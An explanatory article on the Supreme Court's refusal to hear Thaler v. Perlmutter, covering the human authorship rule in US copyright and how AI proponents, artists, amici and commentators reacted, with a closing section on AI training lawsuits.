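# How AI artists, human artists and businesses responded to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter

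## What did the Supreme Court leave in place on 2 March 2026?

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a United States copyright case about a picture that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced with no human contribution. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built the system and wanted to own the copyright in its output. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it had no human author, and two federal courts upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Supporters of AI authorship, artists who use AI, artists who do not, and companies that use AI pictures all responded, and some commentators credited the Court with a decision it had not made.

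### Copyright, registration and two kinds of AI work

Copyright gives the author of a work exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it and to make new works based on it. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" recorded in a lasting medium, such as paper or a computer file for a picture. Protection begins when the author makes the work, without registration, and normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Material that no one holds copyright in is in the public domain, and copyright does not stop anyone from copying it.

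Registration is the Copyright Office's record of a copyright claim. Copyright exists without it, but *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's filing in the Supreme Court, explains why registration matters. The owner of a US work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Office has registered the work or refused to. Some money awards can also depend on registering before the infringement, and a certificate can serve as initial evidence that the copyright is valid.

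The human authorship requirement is the rule that a work must have a human author to receive US copyright. How it applies depends on what the person and the machine each did. "AI-generated" describes a picture, or part of one, whose visible expression came from an AI system, not a person. "AI-assisted" describes a work in which a person used AI but also contributed their own expression. Many people who make pictures with AI write a prompt, the instruction an image generator works from, and then choose among the results or edit them. Thaler told the Copyright Office that no person had done any of this for his picture.

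### From the application to the denial

The picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", shows train tracks leading into a portal, with what PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) describes as green and purple plant imagery around them. Thaler applied to register it on 3 November 2018. According to the Copyright Office's final decision, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office* reprints at length, the form named a system called the "Creativity Machine" as the author and Thaler as the claimant, and gave "ownership of the machine" as the reason for his ownership. A note with the form asked the Office to treat the picture as a work made for hire, the category in which an employer owns the copyright in what an employee creates.

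The Copyright Office refused to register the picture in August 2019. Thaler asked it to reconsider twice, the maximum allowed, each time confirming that an AI had generated the picture autonomously. He argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute. The Office's Review Board turned down the second request on 14 February 2022, and Thaler sued.

Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, signed on 18 August 2023, and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, affirmed on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, with Judge Patricia Millett writing for a three-judge panel. Her opinion gives the application date as 19 May 2019, which conflicts with both the Review Board's decision and Thaler's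 own account. Thaler then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but it denied the request in an order of 12 May 2025, noting that no judge had asked for a vote on it.

Thaler has given inconsistent accounts of his part in making the picture. Before Judge Howell, he argued for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", which contradicted what he had told the Office. After the Supreme Court's denial, the law firm Mayer Brown published a summary, *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case*, stating that Thaler "provided prompts" to the system. That version is still on the legal news site JD Supra, but the firm has corrected the text on its own site. The corrected text, Mayer Brown (2026), reports that Thaler told the firm's lawyers he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture. The correction matters because the earlier version makes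 the case look like a ruling on prompts, which the courts never made.

A party that loses in a federal appeals court can petition the Supreme Court for certiorari, which is the Court's agreement to review the decision. The Court can usually refuse, and four of the nine justices must vote to grant the petition. Thaler filed his on 9 October 2025. His lawyer, Ryan Abbott, argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Copyright Act nowhere limits authorship to people and that the Copyright Office was policing how artists work. He added that if the Office applied its test evenly, many photographs would lose protection too, since a photographer can get copyright in a lucky shot. Abbott also relied on accession, an old property principle under which the owner of a thing owns what it produces.

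On photography, the government replied that none of the cases Abbott cited involved someone naming the camera as the author. On accession, Sauer and colleagues replied that owning the machine might give Thaler the physical copies of its pictures, but that the Act treats owning an object as separate from owning a copyright.

Outsiders on both sides wanted the Court to take the case. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, a group of professors asked the justices to rule for Thaler, while two conservative advocacy organisations asked them to confirm that AI-created works get no copyright. *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (Vadum, 2026) reported that the justices denied the petition in an unsigned order without explanation, and that none dissented.

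### How the D.C. Circuit read the Copyright Act

The Supreme Court's denial of the petition left the D.C. Circuit's opinion as the final ruling in the case, so that opinion's reasoning matters more than the Supreme Court proceedings.

The Copyright Act does not define "author". Millett worked out the meaning from the provisions that use the word, and found that many of them make sense only for a human being:

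- Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author has to be able to own property.
- The term runs for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines do not have lives in that sense.
- When an author dies, the right to end an earlier transfer of the copyright passes to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
- Transferring a copyright takes a document with the owner's signature, and a machine has no legal capacity to sign.

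The opinion adds that authors have a nationality or a domicile, and that joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. When the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that somebody owns, maintains and repairs.

Millett concedes that none of these provisions settles the matter on its own. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote books that received copyright although the law barred them from owning it. Her argument rests on the statute as a whole, which assumes that an author has a set of human attributes, none of which a machine has.

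The other half of the argument is historical. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question for computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". The Office wrote a human-origin rule into its practice manual in 1973. Congress left that rule undisturbed when it passed the present Act in 1976, and Millett inferred that it had adopted the settled meaning. The opinion also relies on a commission that Congress set up to study the subject, which compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter. That evidence is a little weaker, since the commission's final report came out in 1978, two years after the Act. The comparison is still useful evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, which was the question Millett was asking, though one can doubt whether a typewriter is a good comparison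 for a system that produces finished pictures on its own.

Thaler's best textual argument was that the work-for-hire provision treats companies as authors, though they are not human. Abbott pointed out that the rules for these works do not depend on anyone's life or family. The term is fixed at 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, and the heirs' right to end a transfer does not apply. Millett replied that the fixed periods roughly match a human lifespan, which does little to answer this. Her stronger reply is that the Act says the employer "is considered the author", not simply that the employer is the author. On her reading, a human creates the work and the law instantly moves the rights to whoever hired that person, so without a human creator there are no rights to move.

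The same reasoning ruled out Thaler's argument that he was the author of what the Creativity Machine made because the machine was his employee. The Act protects only works of authorship, whether or not they are made for hire, and authorship has to start with a person. The Review Board had rejected the argument in 2022 for a different reason. It found that a work for hire requires an employment contract or a signed agreement, and that the machine could enter into neither.

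The D.C. Circuit did not consider the claim that would have mattered most to other people who use AI, that Thaler was himself the author because he had made and used the machine. Judge Howell had found that Thaler gave up this argument at the Copyright Office, where he had insisted that the picture had no traditional human author. His opening brief on appeal disputed that finding in one bare sentence, which Millett held was not enough to preserve the argument. So the court did not decide whether someone who builds, sets up or instructs an AI system can be the author of its output.

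The D.C. Circuit's ruling also leaves open whether the Constitution itself requires human authors. The Copyright Office had argued that it does, which would mean Congress could not change the rule through ordinary legislation. The court did not need to decide that question because it resolved the case under the Copyright Act, and it told Thaler to take his policy arguments to Congress and the Copyright Office.

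### What a denial of certiorari means

Denying certiorari ends the case and leaves the lower court's decision standing, but it decides nothing about the merits. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in a 1950 memorandum on *Agoston v. Pennsylvania* that a denial means only that fewer than four members of the Court thought review desirable. He repeated the point in *Sheppard v. Ohio* (1956), writing that a denial "in no wise implies that this Court approves" the decision below.

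People who write about law sometimes describe the Court's refusal to hear a case as a ruling. The law professor Michael Dorf (2009), in *When Is a Cert Denial News?*, complained about news outlets that do this, and thought that even the accurate phrase "let stand" could mislead people. The Court took no position on the merits of Thaler's case when it refused to hear it. But Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, a post for the National Constitution Center, says that the Court "agreed" with the government, and Dolente (2026), in *What We're Watching*, a round-up in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, says that it affirmed the lower courts.

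The denial also did not create a national precedent. The D.C. Circuit's opinion binds the federal trial court in Washington and later panels of the same appeals court, but judges in California or New York may read the Act differently. JD Supra's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* calls the opinion "the controlling appellate authority", but it is controlling only inside that circuit. This limit makes little difference to most applicants at present, because the Copyright Office handles claims from the whole country and applies the human authorship requirement to all of them. The appeals court based in Chicago has also held that authors must be human, in a case about a garden, and Sauer and colleagues told the justices that Thaler had found no appeals court that disagreed. Disagreement between appeals courts is one of the usual reasons the Supreme Court takes a case.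 If one arises, the denial does not prevent the Court from taking up the question, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out.

The denial also does not show whether the justices found the question interesting, only that too few voted to hear the case. The docket, the Court's log of filings and orders in the case, provides a little more evidence. SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page shows that the government waived its right to respond in October 2025, and that on 26 November, a day after the petition went to the justices, the Court asked for a response anyway. Sauer (2025), the government's chief lawyer before the Court, then requested an extra month. The justices had the response and Thaler's reply when they considered the petition on 27 February, and they denied it the following Monday. The Court's request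 is a sign of some interest in November, but it does not show whether that interest lasted or which way any justice leaned.

The Court's refusal left the copyright status of AI pictures unchanged. A picture generated wholly by AI had no US copyright before 2 March and has none now. The Verge's headline, which *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal* cites, was that AI-generated art can't be copyrighted after the Court declined to review the rule. That is fair if "AI-generated" means that no person contributed any expression. The most common mistake is to say that all AI art is now in the public domain. An AI-assisted work can have copyright in what a person contributed, even when the AI-generated parts have none. Millett wrote that the rule does not bar copyright in work that people make with the help of AI, so long as the author is a person and not the machine. The Copyright Office registered hundreds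 of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025.

Thaler's case could not settle how much a person has to contribute, because he had claimed to contribute nothing. The main point of The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* is that later cases will have to decide whether a well-crafted prompt is enough or whether the user has to do further work on the picture. The artist Jason Allen, who used more than 600 prompts to refine a single picture, has already brought such a case.

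## How did Thaler, his supporters and artists who use AI respond?

In an email to CNET, a technology news site, Thaler called the denial "a philosophical milestone rather than a defeat", as Gallaga (2026) reported on 4 March in *A Long-Running AI Copyright Question Gets an Answer*. He was unsure whether he would take further legal action. He believed he had brought into the legal system the theoretical question of whether invention and creativity "must remain tied to humans". *Stephen Thaler’s Legendary AI Copyright Losing Streak Ends*, a less sympathetic post on the technology blog Techdirt, lists the agencies and courts that have turned him down and remarks that he keeps going anyway.

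Thaler's email was about DABUS, an AI system that he named as the inventor in a separate set of patent applications. The Supreme Court refused to hear his patent case in 2023. His copyright application named the Creativity Machine, so he seems to have been talking about both campaigns. *Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Copyright Case on AI Art* (2026) reports that when *Art in America* profiled him in 2024, he said DABUS had an early form of consciousness and could experience stress and trauma. He wanted copyright mainly to affirm the system's agency, not to make money. That helps to explain how he could lose at every stage and still call the result a milestone. People who sell AI pictures for a living have more practical reasons to care about copyright.

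Some of Thaler's comments in March seem to conflict with his own petition. *Forget About Getting Your AI Art Copyrighted* (Nayyar, 2026), a report for the art magazine Hyperallergic, quotes him as saying that the law lags behind technology and that "the court addressed what the statute currently allows". The D.C. Circuit did address that, but the Supreme Court did not. More importantly, his lawyer, Abbott, had told the justices that the Copyright Act already allows nonhuman authors. Gallaga reports that Thaler is certain the law as written is meant to exclude "nonhuman inventors". This paraphrase may be loose, but if it is accurate, Thaler now accepts roughly the reading of the statute that Abbott had asked the Court to reject, and his complaint is one for Congress to address.

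Abbott was disappointed by the denial and hoped that the appeals courts would eventually disagree about AI authorship. Three weeks earlier, in Thaler's *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), dated 9 February, he had written that an answer was "urgently needed today as opposed to waiting years for a circuit split". He added that no split could exist yet, because Thaler's case involved the first published refusal to register a work over its use of AI and was the first court challenge to such a refusal. Any lawyer who has just lost will look for another route, but if a favourable ruling in a later case would still be worth having, the denial did less damage than Abbott had predicted.

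### When did Abbott say it would be "too late"?

Some news reports present Abbott's strongest prediction as a reaction to the denial. In PetaPixel's article, Thaler's lawyers say, after the Court declined the appeal, that "it will be too late" even if the Court later overturns the Copyright Office's test. Engadget's *The Supreme Court doesn't care* gives the same impression.

The words come from Abbott's petition of 9 October 2025, almost five months before the denial. Abbott wrote that by the time of any later correction the Office would have done irreversible harm to the development and creative use of AI, but the sentence begins "If the Court denies certiorari". PetaPixel's quotation omits that condition, so readers cannot tell that Abbott was writing before the denial. Bayha (2025) quoted the whole passage on 28 October 2025 in *No Human, No Copyright*, a post on a University of North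 Carolina law journals site, and correctly predicted that the Court would turn the case down.

Abbott made this argument before the denial, when he was trying to persuade the justices that the case could not wait. It was a forecast, so it doesn't show how the denial has affected artists or investors.

### How the rule is supposed to discourage the use of AI

Abbott's forecast depends on an argument about what copyright is for. The Supreme Court has said several times that copyright exists to benefit the public by getting more works made and circulated, and that rewarding authors is a means to that end. Abbott concluded that the Act's purpose is not to protect human authors. On this view, it should not matter whether a person or a machine made a picture, as long as copyright leads to more pictures reaching the public.

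Copyright's incentive has to work on the people who build an AI, run it or publish what it makes, because the machine itself needs no encouragement. Abbott argued that without copyright anyone could use AI-generated pictures for free, so these people would lose their financial reason to produce and distribute them. Creators would then avoid AI and investors would put less money into it, which would also hold back AI outside the creative industries. He called this a "chilling effect", the legal term for what happens when a rule discourages people from doing something it does not forbid. He thought a correction several years later could not make up for the lost time, because AI is spreading quickly now.

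The argument is plausible for people who earn money by controlling copies. An illustrator who licenses pictures, or a publisher who sells a picture book, has less to sell if competitors can legally reproduce the same images. But Abbott overstated the argument when he wrote that the rule would remove "any incentive whatsoever" to use AI for creative work. A shop that needs a picture for its website saves time and money by generating one, whether or not it owns the copyright. Abbott's own petition lists speed, efficiency and lower costs among the reasons people use these tools.

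### The professors' case for independent creators

A group of 14 academics and lawyers, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, made the fullest version of the economic argument in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues, 2025). They filed it on 31 October 2025 in support of Thaler as amici, outsiders who file a brief to influence a court's decision. Like the petition, the brief came before the denial, so it shows what Thaler's supporters argued but not how they reacted.

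The professors wrote that denying copyright lets free-riders exploit work that other people have paid for. They also argued that the Copyright Office's requirement of "sufficient human authorship" creates uncertainty, because applicants cannot tell in advance what will be sufficient. They cited research on entrepreneurship which found that uncertainty leads people to evade rules or leave a market, and suggested that even limited protection would give people more confidence to invest.

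This point about uncertainty is better than the one about free-riders, because it applies to people who contribute something of their own. An artist who spends weeks on a picture with an AI tool may not learn which parts have copyright until the Office examines the application. But the professors overstated the point. They wrote that there appeared to be no US case in which a work made using AI had received copyright protection, even with a substantial human contribution. By then, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. Those registrations do not cover the AI-generated parts, and the professors may have had that limit in mind, but they did not mention it there.

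The professors' most distinctive claim is that the rule may burden individual creators and small businesses most. They cite a report in which 89% of US small businesses used AI for tasks such as data analysis, marketing and public relations, and argue that putting AI-generated works in the public domain would burden these businesses. They do not explain why the burden would be heavier for small businesses than for large ones, although the same rule applies to both. The cost of legal advice is one possible reason, but the professors offer no evidence that small businesses have lost sales or given up on AI because of the rule.

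The professors also argued that copyright for AI works would help disabled artists. They cite a federal arts agency's figures showing that about 6.6% of US artists had a disability in 2022, and note that people who cannot draw or paint can speak a prompt aloud. Their example is Sean Aaberg, the image designer for the board game *Dungeon Degenerates*, who used generative AI to continue working after a stroke. His case is good evidence that AI tools can help disabled artists, but weaker evidence that copyright would, since he took up AI while the human authorship requirement was in force. The professors are reasonably concerned that artists in his position will find it harder to earn money from their AI work, but they do not say whether that happened to him.

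### Has the rule discouraged people from using AI?

The government replied that the claim about investment overstated the importance of the case, IPWatchdog reported. The case concerned only whether a machine could be an author, and the government pointed out that the Copyright Office does not refuse to register a work merely because its author used AI. Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) noted that the government relied on the statute's text and structure and made no policy arguments about innovation. So the government never denied that copyright can encourage investment, only that such a narrow ruling would have the effects Abbott described.

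Abbott had a fair response. He pointed out that the Office makes applicants disclaim any AI-generated part of a work, meaning that they must exclude it from their claim. The principle that defeated Thaler therefore also affects people who did much more than he did. Abbott gave two examples:

- The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, where the Office refused copyright in the images although their maker had written hundreds or thousands of prompts.
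- *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, the picture that Jason Allen refined with more than 600 prompts. It won a Colorado State Fair art competition in 2022, but the Office refused to register it.

The government was right that the decision was narrow, since it covers only works that no person claims to have authored. But Abbott was also right that a lot of people had a stake in the question, because a ruling in Thaler's favour would have applied much more widely. If a picture with no traditional human contribution can have copyright, Allen's presumably can too.

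The main evidence against the chilling effect comes from Thaler's own side. Abbott told the justices that, since Thaler applied in 2018, making AI-generated works had become "a mainstream activity both in the creative industry and by the American public". He expected that most commercial works submitted for registration would soon rely at least partly on generative AI, if they did not already, because companies had built it into Photoshop, Canva and other common design software. The professors also described AI use as widespread. They quoted the head of the Copyright Office as saying that millions of Americans were using generative AI by the autumn of 2022, and cited a McKinsey survey in which 78% of respondents' organisations used AI in at least one business function.

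All of this growth happened while the Copyright Office was refusing to register AI-generated material, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rule makes people avoid AI. Abbott needed the justices to believe both that AI use was too widespread to ignore and that the Office was discouraging it. These could both be true if use would have grown even faster with copyright, but neither he nor the professors offered evidence of that.

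Most of the figures count every kind of AI, so they are weak evidence about pictures in particular. Wondercraft's survey does concern creative work, and found that over 80% of users had brought AI into their creative process, but the company sells AI audio production and surveyed its own customers. The figures also don't separate people who need exclusive rights from people who just need a picture. A survey of how many companies use AI could easily miss a drop in investment in AI-generated picture books, for example.

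Comparing countries would be a better test. British law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, and Chinese courts have recognised copyright in some AI-generated images. Abbott argued that these differences put Americans at a disadvantage, and the professors warned that cautious professionals and companies might move their work abroad. Abbott and the professors showed that the laws differ, but not that anyone had moved. China also supports Abbott's argument less than he suggested, since the professors cited a Chinese ruling against someone whose prompts showed too little creative input.

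Lessig had made a similar forecast when the Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's patent case. Lessig said that decision "jeopardizes billions" of dollars in current and future investment, according to the Allard School of Law's *“AI rights”?*. Two years later, Lessig joined a brief which reported that corporate use of AI was growing every year. That growth is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting the same warning about copyright, though it does not refute the forecast, because patents and copyrights protect different things and use is not the same as investment.

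The claim that the rule keeps people away from AI therefore looks wrong. The rule could well reduce investment in AI works whose value depends on preventing copying, but nobody in the case tested that.

### Responses from people who make things with AI

Lawyers and journalists wrote most of the published commentary on the denial. Few named artists who work with AI seem to have responded publicly in March 2026. The closest substitute is advice for people who use AI tools, in which writers mostly told their readers that Thaler's case was not about them.

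AI Apps for Authors' *Supreme Court Won't Hear AI Copyright Case*, an undated post on a site for writers who use AI, makes this argument to people who design book covers with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly or Canva. According to the post, someone who writes detailed prompts, chooses between the results and makes editorial decisions about the final image provides human creative input, and the courts have not yet ruled on that situation. The Decoder, a news site about AI, similarly described Thaler's case as covering "one extreme scenario".

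That is right about the courts, which have not taken a position on prompts, but it could reassure readers too much. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology of the time, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A writer who generates a cover from prompts and uses it unchanged has a stronger case than Thaler, who disclaimed any traditional authorship, but will probably still fail to register the picture.

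People who tried to draw this distinction also got the basic facts of the case wrong. In one forum thread about the news, a commenter correcting other people said that Thaler wanted the AI to hold the copyright, but Thaler had named the machine as the author and himself as the owner.

The newsletter post *If You're Using AI to Make Art* is more cautious. It warns that people who let AI do 90% of the work cannot expect the Copyright Office to protect them when someone copies the result. (The 90% is a figure of speech, as the Office has no percentage test.) The post cites Kristina Kashtanova, who registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* without properly disclosing that Midjourney had made the images. When the Office found out, it withdrew its registration of the book as a whole. Kashtanova's case is probably more useful to a working artist than Thaler's, because Kashtanova had written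 the prompts and wanted credit for the result.

Others thought the rule was unfair to people like Kashtanova but did not want machines to count as authors. *Dr. Thaler Is Right, in Part*, an article published on the legal commentary site Mondaq while the petition was pending, calls Thaler's main claim unconvincing. It argues that the law should still require a human author but should recognise that people can be creative through generative AI. The law professor Lea Bishop argued similarly in *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae* (2026), which supported neither side, that people who write prompts should need only minimal creativity to qualify as authors. Bishop dated the brief January 2026, but the Artificial Inventor website records a request to file it on 8 March, six days after the Court denied the petition.

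This middle position would help most artists who use AI more than Thaler's would, because it gives the copyright to the person who made the picture, based on what that person contributed. Thaler's theory would give it to whoever owns the machine, or employs it in some legal sense, and an artist who subscribes to an image generator does not own the machine. Abbott did argue that the user of an AI system could own its output, but Thaler built, owned and used his system himself, so the courts never had to decide who would own the output when the builder, owner and user are different people.

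None of these writers argued that people who make AI pictures can do without copyright. Thaler came closest when he said in 2024 that money was not the point, but he still wanted the registration as recognition for his machine.

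## How did artists who work without AI respond?

Several writers in the arts and comics press welcomed the denial on artists' behalf. In The A.V. Club's *Supreme Court blocks another bid to copyright AI art*, Matt Schimkowitz wrote that the justices rarely do anything for society's benefit but that "by refusing to do anything, they've struck a win for artists". *AI-generated art can't be copyrighted*, a report for comics readers on downthetubes, quotes the line and credits it to Paste, a sister magazine of The A.V. Club. The technology site Futurism took a similar tone in Tangermann's *The Supreme Court Just Dealt a Crushing Blow to "AI Artists"*, which ran under the label "Slop Protection". "Slop" is a common insult for low-quality AI content.

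These writers reacted more to the news than to the details of the case. Schimkowitz wrote that Thaler had been seeking the copyright since 2012, though he applied in 2018. Schimkowitz also wrote that the denial reaffirmed the human authorship requirement, but the Court took no position on it. The photography press reacted less strongly. PetaPixel reported the denial without quoting a photographer, and Schonauer (2026) wrote in *The Supreme Court Buried An Easy AI Case*, for Pro Photo Daily, that harder cases were coming.

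Douglas McLennan, who edits the arts news site ArtsJournal, predicted on the day of the denial that "the creative world will treat this as a victory" (*The Supreme Court Just Unleashed the Era of Radioactive Artist IP*, 2026). The press coverage fits that prediction but mostly shows what journalists thought artists should feel. A search found no statement on the denial from the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, the Graphic Artists Guild or the Authors Guild.

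The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026) does not mention Thaler. It leads with *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court decision of 25 March that made it harder to hold internet providers responsible for their customers' copying. The group called that decision "clearly erroneous" and said it would harm creators of all sizes. The group likely focused on *Cox* partly because it changed the law, unlike the Thaler denial.

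### Copyright is for people

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who also makes collages for his blog, welcomed the denial more fully than any other named creator. In Pluralistic's *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, posted the next day, he wrote that copyright is "for humans, and humans alone". He argued that it comes into existence when, and only when, a human does something creative and the act leaves a physical record. He gave the example of a monkey that photographed itself with a camera. The photographer claimed the copyright, but Doctorow says nobody owned it because the monkey took the picture.

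He also pointed out that copyright does not reward work or expense by themselves. A company can spend a fortune compiling a telephone directory and still have no copyright in the listings, because compiling them takes no creativity. This is a good reply to the professors who supported Thaler and complained that other people could free-ride on costly AI-generated work, since American law already lets people copy many things that were expensive to produce.

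Doctorow's account matches how Millett read the Copyright Act, but it doesn't answer Abbott's argument that copyright rewards authors only to get more works to the public. Someone who accepts that purpose could still want to reserve copyright for people because people need the income and machines don't, but would then have to show that doing so gets the public more or better art.

Doctorow also overstated some of the law. He called human authorship the foundation of international copyright law, which overlooks the British rule on computer-generated works. And he wrote that the Supreme Court had "cemented" the human authorship requirement, which the Court cannot do by declining to hear a case.

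### Will clients still need human artists?

Doctorow focused more on bargaining power than on the theory of authorship. He thinks publishers and studios would like to stop paying artists, but that the human authorship requirement gives them a reason to keep paying.

Doctorow argues that because these companies make money by selling copies, they need to stop other people from selling the same thing. He said the only thing they hate more than paying artists is having other people take their products without paying. If a studio generates a picture and pays an artist a small fee for finishing touches, it can claim copyright only in what the artist added, which he described as "a few pixels or vectors rearranged", and anyone can take the rest. To own the whole picture, the studio has to pay people to make all of it.

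He added that artists cannot lose this advantage in a negotiation. A large client can refuse to hire an illustrator who won't sign over a legal right. But no contract can give the client copyright in an AI-generated picture, because that copyright does not exist.

People who invest in AI see the same gap as a problem. The website AI Secrets, which downthetubes quoted, called AI outputs with no human author "legally ownerless" and warned that this makes it harder for a business to keep them exclusive or value them. So the claim that exclusivity matters to some buyers doesn't come only from people who want it to be true.

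The argument is strongest for clients whose business depends on exclusive rights, such as a film studio with a character to protect. It is much weaker for a restaurant that wants a menu picture, since the owner may not care if somebody copies it. McLennan also pointed out that nobody can reliably tell from a finished work whether its maker used AI. A client could generate a picture, say that a person had drawn it and hope that no one asks. That would be risky for a valuable picture, because anyone the client sued for copying it would have a strong reason to find out how it was made, but the risk may never matter for a cheap one. Doctorow gave no figures on whether the rule has protected artists' incomes.

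He also did not want artists to avoid AI altogether. He thinks little of AI art, but he did not object to a writer brainstorming with a chatbot if none of its words reach the final text. He compared this to the deal Hollywood's screenwriters won after their strike, which let writers use AI but barred studios from forcing them to.

### The fear of lawsuits over AI pictures

Another reason for opposing AI copyright is that human artists could be sued for infringing it. This argument was made by the two conservative organisations that asked the justices to rule against AI copyright, Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and the Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund. Both come from the movement around the activist Phyllis Schlafly, and neither is an artists' group. They filed their brief on 12 November 2025, and IPWatchdog summarised it after the denial.

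The groups expected that if AI-generated works could be copyrighted, there would soon be a great many of them. Human creators who borrowed from one could then owe substantial damages, and fear of this would discourage them from speaking and making things. The groups also argued in the brief that fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission, might not protect these creators, because it depends on an author's implied consent to reasonable borrowing and an AI system cannot consent to anything.

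It is reasonable for artists to worry about how many images AI can produce. If those images could be copyrighted, a company could generate millions, far more than a person could make in a lifetime, and look for people to sue. Copyright does not forbid an artist from independently drawing something similar, but the artist might still have to pay a lawyer to prove they hadn't copied.

The point about consent is less convincing. To decide whether a use is fair, the Copyright Act requires judges to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. None of these factors requires the author's consent. If the law gave the copyright to the machine's owner, as Thaler wanted, the owner could consent.

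The Eagles warned that granting copyright to AI works would have a chilling effect, whereas Abbott had warned that denying it would. No one can test the Eagles' forecast against American experience, because the Copyright Office has never knowingly accepted a claim to wholly AI-generated pictures.

The Eagles also wanted a ruling because, after the D.C. Circuit's decision, Congress could still drop the human authorship requirement and other appeals courts could still reject it. "Continued silence by the Court on this issue is no longer helpful," they argued in their brief. They compared the situation to *Feist v. Rural*, the 1991 case about telephone directories in which the justices settled how much originality copyright requires.

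A Supreme Court decision would have bound every lower court and prevented some litigation. Congress could still have changed the law, unless the justices had held that the Constitution requires human authors. The denial left Thaler's picture without copyright, as the Eagles wanted, but didn't give them the national ruling they had asked for.

### Copyright in the output and the legality of training

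Much of the anger behind the welcome was about how companies train image generators, a separate issue. A developer trains one on a very large collection of existing pictures, adjusting the system until it can produce new ones. Artists object that developers copied their work for this without asking or paying. Williams (2024) recorded in *AI and Artists' IP* that when a group of visual artists sued, their lawyers complained of use without "consent, credit, or compensation". Tangermann described critics who think AI companies exploited human artists and have yet to pay them fairly.

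Some people welcomed the denial because they objected to AI systems being trained on artists' work without consent. *AI Art Remains Ineligible for Copyright As Supreme Court Declines to Hear Case*, a post on the Privacy Guides forum, called it welcome news, "especially" given this training, and expressed hope that other countries would pass laws against AI copyright. The poster seems to think that nobody should own the products of a machine built on other people's unpaid work.

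That argument is about fairness, and it played no part in Thaler's defeat. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would apply equally to an image generator whose developer had paid every artist in the collection, because its output would still have no human author.

Thaler's case was about whether anyone can own the copyright in a picture that an AI system produces, while the lawsuits over AI training are about whether developers infringed copyright by copying existing pictures. The training lawsuits depend largely on fair use. Critical Playground's *The Supreme Court Just Clarified One Thing About AI Art* (2026) told its arts readers that the outcome of Thaler's case does not address training.

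The Trump administration treated the two questions separately. It urged the justices not to hear Thaler's case, which surprised Schimkowitz, who thought of the administration as friendly to AI. On 20 March, less than three weeks after the denial, the White House published a plan for AI legislation. According to the Copyright Alliance, the administration states in the plan that it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful but would leave the question to the courts. These positions are compatible because AI developers can sell subscriptions whether or not their customers own the pictures they generate, but a ruling that training infringes copyright could cost the developers a great deal.

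The denial therefore gave artists whose pictures were in a training dataset no money and no new grounds to sue. Visual artists had already sued in January 2023, in what ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) describes as the first copyright case against generative AI companies. The suit now covers Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. On 28 September 2026, Judge William Orrick postponed the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, when he will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of others and whether he can decide any claims without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has not set a trial date.

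Artists' organisations and copyright owners have meanwhile been acting on the use of their work to train AI. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026) lists two new suits by Evox, which owns a library of car photographs. Evox says that a dataset used to train image generators contains links to more than 100,000 of its pictures. The same round-up advertises a Graphic Artists Guild webinar on collective licensing, in which one body grants permissions and collects fees for many artists. It also reports final approval of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors and publishers, worth about $3,000 for each of an estimated 500,000 works. The settlement covers only books, so it pays illustrators nothing for pictures used to train image generators.

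### Would a victory on training help artists?

Doctorow does not think artists should rely on lawsuits over AI training. He believes copyright law already allows developers to make temporary copies of published works to analyse them. He stated this more confidently than court rulings justify. In late July 2026, a Delhi court provisionally found that OpenAI could train on a news agency's articles, while a Munich court found that the music generator Suno contained copies of songs and ruled against the company.

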